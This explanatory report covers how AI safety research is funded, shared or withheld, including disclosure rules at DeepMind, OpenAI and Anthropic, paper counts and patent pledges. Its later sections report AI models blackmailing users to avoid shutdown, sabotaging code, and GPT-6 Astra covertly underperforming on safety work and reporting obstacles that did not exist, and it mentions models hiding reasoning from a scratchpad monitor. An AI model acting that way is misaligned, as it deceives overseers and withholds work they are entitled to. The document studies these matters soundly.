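# Public-private partnerships and intellectual property in funding AI safety research

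## Why safety research may be underfunded or kept private

AI safety research aims to prevent accidents, misuse or loss of control of AI systems, and includes ways of testing for these risks. Much of it happens inside frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies decide which safety questions to fund and whether to share the results. Governments can influence both decisions by sharing the cost of research, changing companies' rights over their discoveries, or legally requiring companies to disclose what they know. These policies all respond to a problem that economists described decades before large AI models existed. Research is expensive to do but cheap to copy, so whoever pays for it rarely collects all of its benefits.

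### Public goods and spillovers

A public good, such as a stable climate, is something that one party can use without leaving less for others, and that it is hard to stop others from using. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, contrasts public goods with goods that lack one or both of these features. Oil lacks both, since burning a barrel uses it up and the owner of an oil field can keep others out. Ocean fish lack the first, because they can run out, but it is hard to keep boats away. A satellite network lacks only the second, because it can take on another user at no loss to the rest, but its operator can shut out anyone who doesn't pay.

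Any number of companies can train their models with the same safety method without depleting the knowledge behind it. But the company that holds that knowledge decides whether others can access it, so it becomes a public good only when the company publishes it.

A spillover is a benefit of research that goes to parties who did not pay for it, as when other firms copy a result or learn from it. In *A Toolkit of Policies to Promote Innovation*, Bloom, Van Reenen and Williams (2019) cite an estimate, based on three decades of data on US firms, that research returns about 60% to society and about 15% to the firm that pays for it. They treat the gap as a case for much larger public subsidies. However, the estimate covers corporate research in general, not AI safety work specifically. Returns on research are also easy to overstate. The economist Zvi Griliches calculated a return of 700% a year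 on research into hybrid corn, but conceded that this was like pricing a successful oil well without counting the dry holes.

The standard theory of why private firms spend too little on research comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who gave three reasons in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). First, nobody can predict what research will find, and a firm can't buy insurance against failure, because the insurance would weaken its incentive to succeed. Second, inventors can't charge everyone who benefits from their work. If one inventor discovers that a metal resists heat, a second inventor who then tests related metals is using that discovery too, but no workable patent system could make the second inventor pay for it. Third, information costs almost nothing to pass on once it exists, so any price high enough to reward the inventor keeps away some people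 who could have used it. Arrow expected the shortfall to be worst in basic research, which is useful mainly as an input to other research.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that the products of AI safety research are mostly intangible and that its costs are fixed and come before a company has sold anything. When more competitors share a market, each sells less and has more trouble recovering those costs. Trout argues for compulsory insurance and has a commercial interest in it, as an employee of a company that insures AI risks, but this part of the argument is textbook economics. Many of the people AI harms are also not customers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, give the example of fake intimate images, which harm the victim and mostly not the developer of the image generator. A company gains little from research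 that prevents harm it would not have had to pay for.

### Funding and publishing as separate decisions

Suppose a piece of safety research costs 10 and the result is worth 6 to each of five developers. The total value to them is 30, before counting any benefit to the public, but no developer will spend 10 to gain 6. Two developers could pay 5 each and both come out ahead by 1. If the result then reached everyone, however, the three that paid nothing would come out ahead by 6, so each developer would prefer to wait for others to pay, which economists call free-riding.

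Suppose the research costs only 4. One developer will fund it alone, since 6 is more than 4, and then has to decide whether to publish. Publishing improves its reputation with customers, recruits and regulators, which is worth, say, 1, but gives up the lead that comes from being the only company with the result. The table shows the developer's net gain or loss for different research costs and different values of the lead.

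| Cost of the research | Value of the lead | Keeps the result | Publishes it | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 6 + 3 − 4 = 5 | 6 + 1 − 4 = 3 | Funds it and keeps it |
| 10 | 3 | 6 + 3 − 10 = −1 | 6 + 1 − 10 = −3 | Does not fund it |
| 10 | 5 | 6 + 5 − 10 = 1 | 6 + 1 − 10 = −3 | Funds it only if it can keep it |

When the research costs 4, the developer gains 2 by keeping the result secret, and the other four developers miss out on a total of 24. If a government only reimbursed the cost, nothing would change, because the developer would have done the research anyway and would still gain more from secrecy. If the government instead offered slightly more than 2 on condition of publication, the developer would publish the result.

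When the research costs 10 and the lead is worth 3, money alone is enough to get the work done, but the grant's conditions determine who can use the result. An unconditional grant of 2 produces a result that stays private, while a grant of 4 that requires publication produces one that all five developers can use.

Real funders don't have these numbers. The developer knows best what its lead is worth and has an incentive to exaggerate it, and Bloom and colleagues note that governments often know less about a project's quality than firms or investors do. The table also leaves out how competitors react to each other and to regulators, which formal models of safety investment include.

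Keeping safety research private often gives a company a larger lead over competitors than the word "safety" suggests. Blomquist and colleagues describe safety and capability as entangled, because some safety measures also make a model more capable and others work only on a capable model. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably both reduces accidents and improves the product, so publishing it helps competitors do both.

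### When the market pays for safety, and when secrecy helps

Companies still invest in some kinds of safety, because customers will pay for products that don't fail. Trout's example is hallucination, the tendency of language models to present made-up claims as fact. It keeps banks and other cautious businesses from relying on AI. A developer that solved it would win a great deal of business, so developers invest in solving it. Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, similarly argue that uncertainty about risk is a major obstacle to selling AI to large companies. Some suppliers have promised to cover customers' losses without limit.

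Rivalry can even push research spending too high. Bloom and colleagues describe drug companies that spend billions on a medicine barely better than a competitor's because the small improvement captures most of the market, so much of the gain is business taken from someone else. Part of the "lead" in the table is also business taken from rivals, which is one reason society loses less than the developer does when publication eliminates the lead.

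Trout argues that companies racing for market share have little reason to study rare catastrophes that may never happen and that customers can't observe. The evidence that companies actually neglect this research is weaker than the theoretical argument. Trout cites reports of rushed safety tests, OpenAI's decision to disband a team working on the control of future superhuman systems, and a survey in which about 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have more priority. When the survey's examples of safety research included everyday problems such as biased decisions, about the same share wanted more priority, but fewer answered "much more". This fits Trout's view that work on catastrophes is the most neglected part of safety research. However, the survey measures opinions about priorities, not company spending.

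Secrecy can also be reasonable, as the last row of the table shows. In that case, the developer does the research only because it can keep the result private. If a law forced publication, the research wouldn't happen, and not even that one company would have the result. Arrow saw the same difficulty. Basic research is likely to be worth a firm's money only if other firms can't use the findings, but keeping the findings from them slows their research. Security is another reason to withhold work that could help an attacker, or that would spread dangerous capabilities along with the safety method.

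### What patents and trade secrets protect

A company that wants to keep control of a result can apply for a patent, which generally requires disclosing the invention publicly, or keep the result as a trade secret.

A patent is a time-limited right to stop others from using an invention, granted in return for publishing how it works. Most countries follow the minimum rules in TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's intellectual property treaty. The invention must be new, involve an inventive step and have an industrial use. The owner can prevent others from making, using, selling or importing a patented product, or from using a patented process. Protection must last at least 20 years from the filing date. The applicant must describe the invention clearly and completely enough for a skilled person to carry it out, and a country may also require the best method the inventor knows. Patent offices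 generally publish applications after 18 months. Competitors can therefore read about a patented safety method but may not use it without permission. Governments can authorise use without the owner's consent, but only under conditions that include adequate payment.

A trade secret is commercially valuable information that the law protects for as long as its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Protection requires no registration or disclosure and has no expiry date. The World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, lists software algorithms, source code and experimental research data as typical examples in its *Frequently Asked Questions* on trade secrets. Reasonable steps include limiting access, marking documents as confidential and having employees and business partners sign confidentiality agreements. The law thus gives a company a reason to restrict access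 to research that it might otherwise share informally.

Trade secret protection is weaker than a patent's because it works only against people who obtain the secret dishonestly. The U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) counts theft, bribery and espionage as improper means, but expressly allows reverse engineering (taking a product apart to see how it works) and independent discovery. A competitor who discovers the same method independently may use it, and may even patent it. Trade secret protection also ends once the secret becomes public.

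For AI developers, secrecy often looks more attractive than patenting. WIPO advises that secrecy suits manufacturing processes better than products, because buyers can take a product apart. A training method is much like a manufacturing process, since users see the model's answers but can't easily work out how the company produced them. Much safety research could also never qualify for a patent. A company that discovers that a certain safeguard fails, for example, has nothing to patent and can protect the finding only by keeping it secret. Such secrets do leak, however. Arrow observed in 1962 that employees take knowledge with them when they change firms, and that any productive use of information reveals some of it.

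### Arrow's disclosure paradox

A developer could in principle sell its results instead of publishing them or keeping them private, but Arrow explained why markets for information work badly. Buyers can't tell what information is worth without seeing it, and once they have seen it, they no longer need to pay for it. Suppose a developer offers a competitor a reliable test for deceptive behaviour in models. The competitor can't judge the test from a vague description, but a full explanation would let it build the test itself. Bloom and colleagues note that entrepreneurs face the same problem when they pitch investors an idea they haven't yet patented.

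Patents and confidentiality agreements partly solve this problem. Arrow wrote that the paradox disappears if the seller keeps enforceable rights over the use of the information, which a patent provides. Sellers of trade secrets usually have the buyer sign a confidentiality agreement before seeing the information. Without these protections, buyers have to guess the value of a result from what similar information was worth in the past, so they overpay for some results and pass over others that they needed.

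A government that wants to buy a safety result and release it to everyone has the same trouble judging what it would get. A confidentiality agreement lets officials examine the result before buying it, but the public doesn't see it unless the government completes the purchase.

### Forms of public-private partnership

A public-private partnership in research is shared work to which a public body and a company both contribute, whether through money, staff, computing power or access to a model. (In construction, the term usually refers to arrangements such as a private firm building and running a toll road.) Four forms matter most for AI safety.

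In a joint research agreement, employees of both sides work on the same question under a contract that sets in advance who will own the results and what each side may publish. The American version is the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), between a federal laboratory and an outside party. These agreements typically protect the confidential information a company brings to the partnership, since few companies would otherwise share anything worth studying.

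Companies can contribute to a grant fund that pays outside researchers, usually at universities or non-profits. They give up some control over the work, and the fund can require an open licence, which lets anyone use, copy and adapt the results. This is the conditional grant from the numerical example, with industry providing part of the money.

Companies can also donate computing power or access to their models. Bengio and colleagues report that developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars and that companies have internal systems more capable than those they offer the public. Outside researchers can't reproduce such systems, so access may be more useful to them than money. Donating access also lets the company keep a say in who studies its models and on what terms.

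Under a testing agreement, a company lets a public body examine a model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards, often before release. The government learns things it could not have found out alone, but the confidentiality terms determine whether anyone else learns them.

Arrow compared a government research contract to hiring a professional. The government pays for the researcher's time and best judgement, because payment by results would leave the researcher with a risk that is hard to insure. This weakens the incentive to succeed, though the hope of winning the next contract partly offsets that. Paying for the work also doesn't guarantee that the findings will be made public, so a funder that wants this has to write it into the contract.

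## What Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic publish and withhold

Outsiders have no list of the safety research that AI companies have finished but kept private. They rely on journalists' interviews with staff, employees' accounts of their own workplaces, and researchers' counts of published papers. These sources establish that some work stays unpublished, but they are much weaker evidence of how much is withheld and why.

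### Google DeepMind

In April 2025, the Financial Times cited seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists in reporting that the company had made it harder for its researchers to publish, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Researchers now had to convince several staff members before releasing a paper, and DeepMind held back some generative AI papers for six months if it considered them strategically sensitive. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, writes that DeepMind wanted to keep competitors from benefiting from its research. The rules particularly affected studies that could expose weaknesses in its products or reveal commercially valuable techniques. DeepMind responded that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so its teams could keep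 contributing to the field.

Researchers also said that DeepMind had held back results in which Google's own models performed poorly, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. These claims concern AI research in general, so they don't establish how much safety research DeepMind delayed or stopped. A six-month embargo is milder than a ban, but the company may have replaced a model by the time a paper about its dangerous flaw comes out.

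In August 2025, 60 UK lawmakers accused DeepMind of a breach of trust over its delayed safety report on the Gemini 2.5 Pro model, according to Nolan (2025) in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*.

Employees who disagree with such decisions may not feel free to talk about them. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* describes a clause in some British DeepMind contracts that bars staff from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. After two researchers who had resigned drew attention to the clause in October 2026, a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce it against people who leave. Google has since dropped the post-employment part for new hires, but existing contracts are unchanged. British law voids any term that would stop a worker from making a legally protected disclosure, for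 example about a danger to health and safety. One employee suspected that the clause was there to intimidate people even if no court would enforce it. The clause restricts criticism, not scientific publication, but most of what the public knows about withheld research comes from former employees.

### OpenAI

OpenAI had a similar dispute earlier, in June 2024, when nine current and former employees accused it of recklessness and secrecy. They said it had asked departing staff to sign restrictive non-disparagement agreements (*OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance*, Honolulu Star-Advertiser, 2024).

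Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that many people at the company worked on safety but most of their work was never published, and that OpenAI should do more to release it. Most of the safety work French-Owen saw dealt with practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm and help with biological weapons, rather than AI systems seeking power.

Other insiders gave conflicting accounts that year. One employee said OpenAI published most of its research on extreme risks but had done little of it. Another person familiar with the company reported resistance to publishing such work on several projects. A former policy researcher said approval had become harder to get, especially for papers that described a problem without offering a solution. These accounts are informal and mostly anonymous, and they could all be true, since a large company may let one team publish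 freely while obstructing another.

Talking to outside experts is a less formal way of sharing research, and it became a subject of dispute in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate an incident that summer in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked the software company Hugging Face. Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, two safety organisations that OpenAI had allowed to examine its internal records of the attack. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni and Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how they communicated with outside safety organisations. Balesni denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing her was access to an executive's email.

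OpenAI replied that all three researchers had violated its policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It said it doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns and that it agreed with the researchers' recommendations, which included continued work with outside evaluators.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right, but the dismissals may discourage sharing whoever is right. In an open letter quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three wrote that former colleagues were now unsure where they stood. Employees who can't tell which conversations with outsiders are allowed have good reason to talk to outsiders less.

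### Anthropic

There is less evidence about Anthropic's internal rules. A prominent technical employee said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when doing so hurt it commercially, though it didn't publish everything. In 2025, a senior researcher there gave a similar description, saying that researchers were generally free to publish, but that writing a paper took time away from other work, so teams weighed how useful a result would be to others against the effort of writing it up.

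Both were unnamed employees speaking informally about their own employer, and no journalist has published an investigation of Anthropic comparable to the one on DeepMind. Their description fits some of what Anthropic has released, including embarrassing findings about its own Claude models, but it doesn't show what the company does in the hardest case, when a result is both important for safety and commercially valuable.

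### Two counts of published papers

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) looked for papers the three companies published from January 2022 to July 2024 on technical ways to develop AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They searched the companies' websites by hand and used a program to search a preprint server for papers with certain safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They then assigned each paper to the research area that fitted best.

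The first version of the study counted 61 papers. Errors in the code had excluded some, and the corrected version of September 2024 counts 80. The table uses the corrected figures and condenses the study's analysis of each area's commercial appeal.

| Research area | Papers | Commercial incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback (training models on judgements of their answers) | 31 | Strong, because it makes products more helpful and less offensive |
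| Mechanistic interpretability (working out how a model produces its answers) | 19 | Attracts technical recruits and may help companies comply with rules on explaining decisions |
| Robustness (reliable behaviour on unusual or hostile inputs) | 10 | Opens up high-stakes uses |
| Safety evaluations (tests for dangerous abilities or tendencies) | 9 | Helps satisfy regulators and lets companies shape the tests |
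| Power-seeking | 3 | Weak, because limits on it could make AI agents less useful |
| Honesty | 3 | Makes answers more reliable |
| Safety by design (alternatives to current methods of building AI) | 2 | Weak, because any benefit is distant and speculative |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) | 2 | Helps with privacy law and with showing that a model is safe |
| Model organisms (deliberately flawed models built for study) | 1 | Weak or negative, because findings may cause alarm or invite regulation |
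| Multi-agent safety (risks from AI systems interacting) | 0 | Mixed, because it helps AI agents work together but blame for failures is hard to assign |
| Control (limiting the harm a model can do even if it has bad aims) | 0 | Not among the areas the authors expect to stay neglected |

Fifty of the 80 papers are about human feedback or interpretability. Delaney and colleagues expect model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design to progress slowly unless governments, philanthropists or academics pay for them. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency was already putting £59 million of public money into Guaranteed Safe AI, a form of safety by design that aims to prove mathematically that a system's risk stays below a set level.

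Incentives don't explain everything in the table. Delaney and colleagues suggest that the many interpretability papers may reflect Anthropic's history and values. They credit Anthropic with 12 of 17 papers in that area, but their corrected total is 19, so Anthropic's exact share is unclear.

The count is also a poor way to rank the companies. In the comments on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a LessWrong post about the study, the DeepMind researcher Arthur Conmy said the study had missed about half of DeepMind's interpretability work. Delaney answered that the missing papers had neither the right words in their titles nor a link on DeepMind's website. Adding such papers for only one company would have made the comparison inconsistent. The study did include some of Anthropic's short research updates because Anthropic's website listed them as papers, so a company's count depends partly on what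 it calls a paper.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers a much larger sample of 9,439 papers on generative AI, written from January 2020 to March 2025 by researchers at the same three companies, at Meta and Microsoft, or at six US universities. With the help of a language model, Strauss and colleagues identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 from companies and 795 from universities. For much of the analysis they divided credit by authorship, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI. The total of 9,439 may include the safety papers twice, because the paper's own breakdown lists 8,261 papers as "all generative AI" and reaches 9,439 only if the 1,178 safety papers are added.

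Strauss and colleagues define safety research more broadly than Delaney and colleagues, including problems with products already in use, such as bias and made-up answers. They found that companies increasingly concentrated on training and testing models before release. Only 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes problems in deployed systems, such as misinformation, persuasion, or medical and financial use. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have commercial reasons to avoid studying harm from their own products. That can't be the whole explanation, since only 6% of university papers dealt with these problems. Academics also lack the data, because companies control the records of how people use their models. Strauss and colleagues write that when companies do give academics access, the companies typically require approval before publication.

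Neither study can measure how much research a company keeps private. A company that completes 20 projects and publishes 15 has the same count as one that completes 100 and publishes 15. A low count in a research area could mean that companies neglect it, or that they do a lot of work on it but don't publish it. Delaney and colleagues suspect the second is true of robustness, because a paper on how a company defends its models may help people attack them. Stein-Perlman points out that counting papers also ignores their quality.

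### Reasons for withholding research

Because of the reporting on DeepMind, the best-documented reason for withholding research is to keep a lead over competitors. It is less certain that this often applies to safety research, but some safety methods have proved very valuable commercially. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between its answers, began as a safety technique and went on to make chatbots far more helpful. Makers of self-driving cars, who also choose whether to publish or withhold safety information, have treated their crash data as a competitive asset. A funder that wanted safety results published would have to pay most for the most commercially useful ones.

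Companies may also withhold research to protect their reputations. There is some evidence of this, though much of it concerns other kinds of research. Apart from the claims about DeepMind's unflattering results, the clearest example is OpenAI's economic research. Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* summarises reporting by Wired that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing findings that AI could harm the economy. At least two members of the economic research team left, partly in frustration. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team was starting to act as the company's propaganda arm. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, then told staff that the company should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects, because it was putting AI into the world. That is a reasonable aim, but a rule against publishing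 problems without solutions would hold back the findings that outsiders most need to start looking for solutions.

Companies may also fear regulation and lawsuits, which Delaney and colleagues say could discourage work on model organisms. If a company builds a deceptive model to study it, it produces evidence that such models are possible, which could strengthen the case for new rules. If one of its products later causes harm, a court may be more likely to find the company negligent because its own research had shown evidence of the danger. Interpretability research could be discouraged in a similar way, because it could make it practical for governments to demand explanations of a model's decisions, although a company with a lead in interpretability might welcome that. Strauss and colleagues warn that sharing data on deployed systems may expose companies to liability, and suggest legal protection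 for those that share it. These concerns are plausible but conjectural, as neither study identifies a company that withheld a result for this reason. If the motive is real, a right to redact trade secrets, as in California's and New York's AI laws, wouldn't remove it.

Companies might also withhold safety papers because future models could learn from them. Developers train models on internet text, which can include papers on how to catch models misbehaving. In some experiments, researchers give a model a "scratchpad" for its reasoning and tell it that nobody will read it. A later model that had learned of the trick from a published paper might keep its real reasoning off the scratchpad. The safety researcher Alex Turner, who has written about models picking up bad behaviour from text that predicts it, opposed self-censorship by people who are pessimistic about AI because Turner thought their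 writing was too small a part of the training data to make much difference. None of the employees' accounts mentions a company withholding a paper for this reason, so it remains a conjecture too.

The most mundane reason companies leave research unpublished is that writing papers takes a lot of work. Anthropic's researchers described the trade-off between writing papers and doing other work, and people at OpenAI said the company rewards staff more for improving its products than for writing papers. This may explain why much routine work, such as small improvements to existing safeguards, is never published. It is also the cheapest obstacle to remove. A funder could pay someone to write up the results, and companies can accept less polished write-ups. OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog*, for instance, carries what the company calls informal updates.

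If effort is the main obstacle to publishing, unpublished studies should mostly be minor ones, and good and bad news should be equally likely to go unpublished. If companies are protecting their reputation, bad news should go unpublished more often. Someone with access to a company's internal list of projects could check this fairly easily, but outsiders can't.

### The dual-use argument for secrecy

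Some safety research is dual-use, meaning it can help people cause harm as well as prevent it. The best-known early case is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI initially withheld the larger versions because people might use them to mass-produce fake news or reviews, then released them in stages. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that partial secrecy was futile.

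Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, suggest judging such cases by comparing what attackers and defenders would gain from publication. Attackers gain little if they would have discovered the information anyway or lack the skill to use it, so those who gain most can apply a result but could not have found it themselves. Publication helps defenders if they learn something new, a good defence exists, and that defence can spread quickly and cheaply.

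Publishing a flaw in ordinary software often helps defenders, because the manufacturer can usually write a fix within weeks and send it to users over the internet. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. There was no simple and fully effective remedy short of replacing the master-key system, so the finding was useful to burglars long before most buildings could respond. Shevlane and Dafoe think that openness probably brings weaker security benefits in AI than in computer security. A trick that defeats one chatbot's safeguards may resemble a software flaw, because the developer can block it, but a weakness that comes from how all language models learn is more like the lock flaw, because it is harder to fix.

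They also reject the common excuse that someone else will soon publish the same result, because if every researcher reasoned this way, nobody would withhold anything. They recommend asking what decision one would want the whole field to adopt.

This argument justifies less secrecy than it may seem to. A company can publish the main insight without working code, share details only with trusted scientists, or release a defence before describing the attack. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave out the other benefits of publication, such as scientific progress, which may outweigh the harm to security. Their analysis focuses on deliberate misuse, and the case for secrecy is weaker for research on preventing accidents, where there may be no attacker to help. Delaney and colleagues consider interpretability research relatively unproblematic to publish.

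When a company withholds research for security reasons, outsiders can't check those reasons without seeing the research. A company could therefore hide an embarrassing result by calling it dangerous. A public body with confidential access could judge whether the danger is real, which is one advantage of a testing agreement over a promise to publish.

### Reasons for publishing

Companies also have selfish reasons to publish, and recruitment is probably the strongest. Many researchers want the recognition that publishing brings, and Delaney and colleagues note that technical candidates can tell when interpretability research is impressive, even if customers can't.

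Figures from Zeki Data, a British data company, are consistent with this. In 2022–23, DeepMind made 49% of the hires that Zeki tracked for research and advanced-engineering roles across Europe, Africa and the Middle East. By 2025–26, its share was down to 18.6%. Its global ratio of arrivals to departures in these roles fell from about 12 to 1 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 to 1 in the third quarter of 2026. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules. Zeki's researchers say the rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to people who care about research.

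However, the figures don't separate the effect of the publication rules from other changes over those years. Competitors offered very high pay and shares that could rise sharply in value, and current and former employees also mentioned low morale and frustration over Google's position in the AI race. OpenAI was gaining staff rapidly despite complaints about its own secrecy.

A reputation for safety can also win customers and soften the public reaction to an accident, which gives a company reason to publish its successes in particular. Less obviously, safety research can give a company influence over standards. The EU's AI Act requires evaluations of general-purpose models, but in 2024 standards bodies still had to decide what that meant in practice, and regulators may adopt a good test that a company develops early. Delaney and colleagues point out that company-designed tests can benefit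 everyone, because developers know technical details that outsiders don't. Such tests can also look rigorous but be easy to pass. They therefore recommend public and philanthropic funding for safety evaluations even if companies already do a lot of this work.

### Publishing against apparent interest

Despite these pressures, companies sometimes publish results that make them look bad. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that models from across the industry, including Claude, would blackmail a user in some experimental scenarios to avoid being shut down. A follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, described four more kinds of failure in frontier models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Some observers complained that news coverage of such findings vilified Claude, which would harm Anthropic for being open. Testing competitors' models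 as well limits that harm, because readers can see that the problem affects more than one company.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's results, which were published on the same day as OpenAI's. The tests covered behaviour such as flattering users, helping with misuse and trying to avoid being shut down. Each company let a competitor publish unfavourable results about its models. The risk was limited, because the tests covered only models that were already public, and OpenAI had launched a newer one, GPT-5, by the time the results appeared.

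On 4 November 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had been doing worse work on safety research without disclosing it. *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, summarises the report in detail. OpenAI first noticed the problem on 20 August, after staff complained that Astra abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. One project to study sabotage by AI models had been stuck for days, and moved quickly once the researcher switched models.

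To test for the problem, OpenAI created pairs of coding tasks that differed only in names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and about 16% in the other, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no difference. The gap was 4.7 percentage points after OpenAI removed the cases in which Astra openly refused or its written reasoning showed a decision to hold back, and 0.75 points after OpenAI also removed every case in which that reasoning included even a brief ethical doubt. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically sabotaging safety research, and considered excessive caution the simplest explanation.

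*GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, collected reactions to the report. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called the finding terrifying if true. Mowshowitz was also alarmed, but praised OpenAI for sharing results that looked so bad. OpenAI couldn't count on keeping the problem secret, because people outside the company used the same model. An employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety non-profit, had already described similar behaviour in September.

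Outsiders could not have produced the whole report, because part of it draws on records of OpenAI employees' everyday use of Astra, which only OpenAI held and could choose to disclose. OpenAI found that the model's reasoning showed a decision to withhold help silently in 0.25% of safety requests, compared with 0.11% of requests for capabilities research.

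## OpenAI's patent pledge and the role of patents in safety research

In October 2024, OpenAI made a patent pledge, which is a patent holder's public promise not to enforce its patents, or to enforce them only under stated conditions. If the pledge holds, other developers can use any safety method OpenAI has patented without fear of a patent lawsuit. This helps them only if OpenAI is bound by the pledge and actually patents its safety methods, and there are reasons to doubt both.

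### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's *Our approach to patents* (2025) contains a one-sentence pledge, which follows some general remarks about innovation and begins "We pledge to only use our patents defensively". A party loses this protection if it threatens or asserts a claim against OpenAI, starts a proceeding against it, helps someone else do so, or engages in "activities that harm us or our users".

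The pledge covers everyone, without requiring them to sign up or make a matching promise, and OpenAI lists no excluded patents. But the pledge applies only to patents. Shubha Ghosh, a professor of intellectual property law, points out in Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Discusses OpenAI’s Recent Patent Pledge* that OpenAI can still sue under copyright, trade secret and contract law.

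OpenAI doesn't define "defensively". Technology companies usually mean that they hold patents to deter lawsuits, because a competitor that sues them can expect a lawsuit in return. Calvin and Leung (2020), in *Who owns artificial intelligence?*, quote a Google patent lawyer who called this "mutually assured destruction". Under that meaning, the conditions about claims and proceedings mostly describe when a defensive patent holder would sue anyway. However, OpenAI wrote "a claim", not "a patent claim". Read literally, the pledge would no longer protect a newspaper that sues OpenAI over copyright, and it might not protect an academic who helps the newspaper as an expert witness.

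The condition about harm is the broadest. The American law firm MBHB argues in *OpenAI's patent licensing "promise" is not what it seems* (2024) that it could apply to anyone who competes with OpenAI or criticises it, even fairly. It could also apply to safety researchers, because someone who publishes a way around ChatGPT's safeguards arguably harms OpenAI, and may harm its users if criminals exploit the flaw before OpenAI fixes it. OpenAI may only want to be able to act against, say, a fraudster who copies its technology to deceive its users, but it didn't limit the condition to such cases. It also didn't explain who decides whether harm has occurred, or whether a party that stops the harmful activity can regain its protection.

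### Whether a court would enforce the pledge

OpenAI also didn't specify how long the pledge lasts, whether it can be withdrawn, or whether it binds a company that buys the patents. PatentVest's *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026), an analysis by a patent research company, found no record of OpenAI suing anyone for patent infringement as of July 2026, so the pledge is untested. The closest precedent concerns Covid-19 vaccines.

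On 8 October 2020, the drug company Moderna announced that "while the pandemic continues" it would not enforce its Covid-19 patents against companies making vaccines for the disease. On 7 March 2022, it said it would never enforce them over vaccines made solely for 92 low- and middle-income countries, but expected companies elsewhere to respect them. That September, it sued Pfizer and BioNTech in the UK. The two companies argued that the pledge protected them until 5 May 2023, when the World Health Organization declared the Covid-19 emergency over.

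In *Pfizer Inc & Anor v Modernatx Inc* (2024), Mr Justice Richards of the High Court decided that Moderna's pledge had protected Pfizer and BioNTech, but only for 17 months. By promising not to enforce its patents, Moderna had consented to the use of its inventions. Under UK law, consent is a defence to infringement even without a contract. But a company can withdraw its consent, and Moderna had done so with its March 2022 update, without having to give any notice.

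To keep their protection after that date, Pfizer and BioNTech needed to show that Moderna could not withdraw the pledge. They first argued that the pledge was an offer they had accepted by making vaccines, which created a binding contract under Massachusetts law. The judge disagreed. Moderna had ended its announcement with the standard warning that American listed companies attach to statements about the future, which described them as "neither promises nor guarantees". Moderna had not defined when the pandemic would end, and Pfizer and BioNTech conceded that they had not relied on the pledge when they made their vaccines.

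Their other argument was that Moderna had waived its rights under US federal law. The judge held that a temporary promise not to sue was not a waiver. Even if it had been one, Moderna could retract it until the other side had materially changed its position in reliance on it.

The legal scholar Jorge Contreras had taken the opposite view in the Petrie-Flom Center's *No Take-Backs* (2022), arguing that such pledges bind the company because it expects others to rely on them. In the Center's *Moderna's U.K. Vaccine Patent Pledge Cut Short by Boilerplate* (2024), written after the ruling, he blamed the result on the standard warning. The warning only partly explains the ruling, because the judge also found that Pfizer and BioNTech had neither accepted an offer nor given anything in return. A German court agreed that Moderna had revoked its permission on 7 March 2022, according to JUVE Patent's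 *Moderna and Freshfields triumph in Düsseldorf against BioNTech and Pfizer*.

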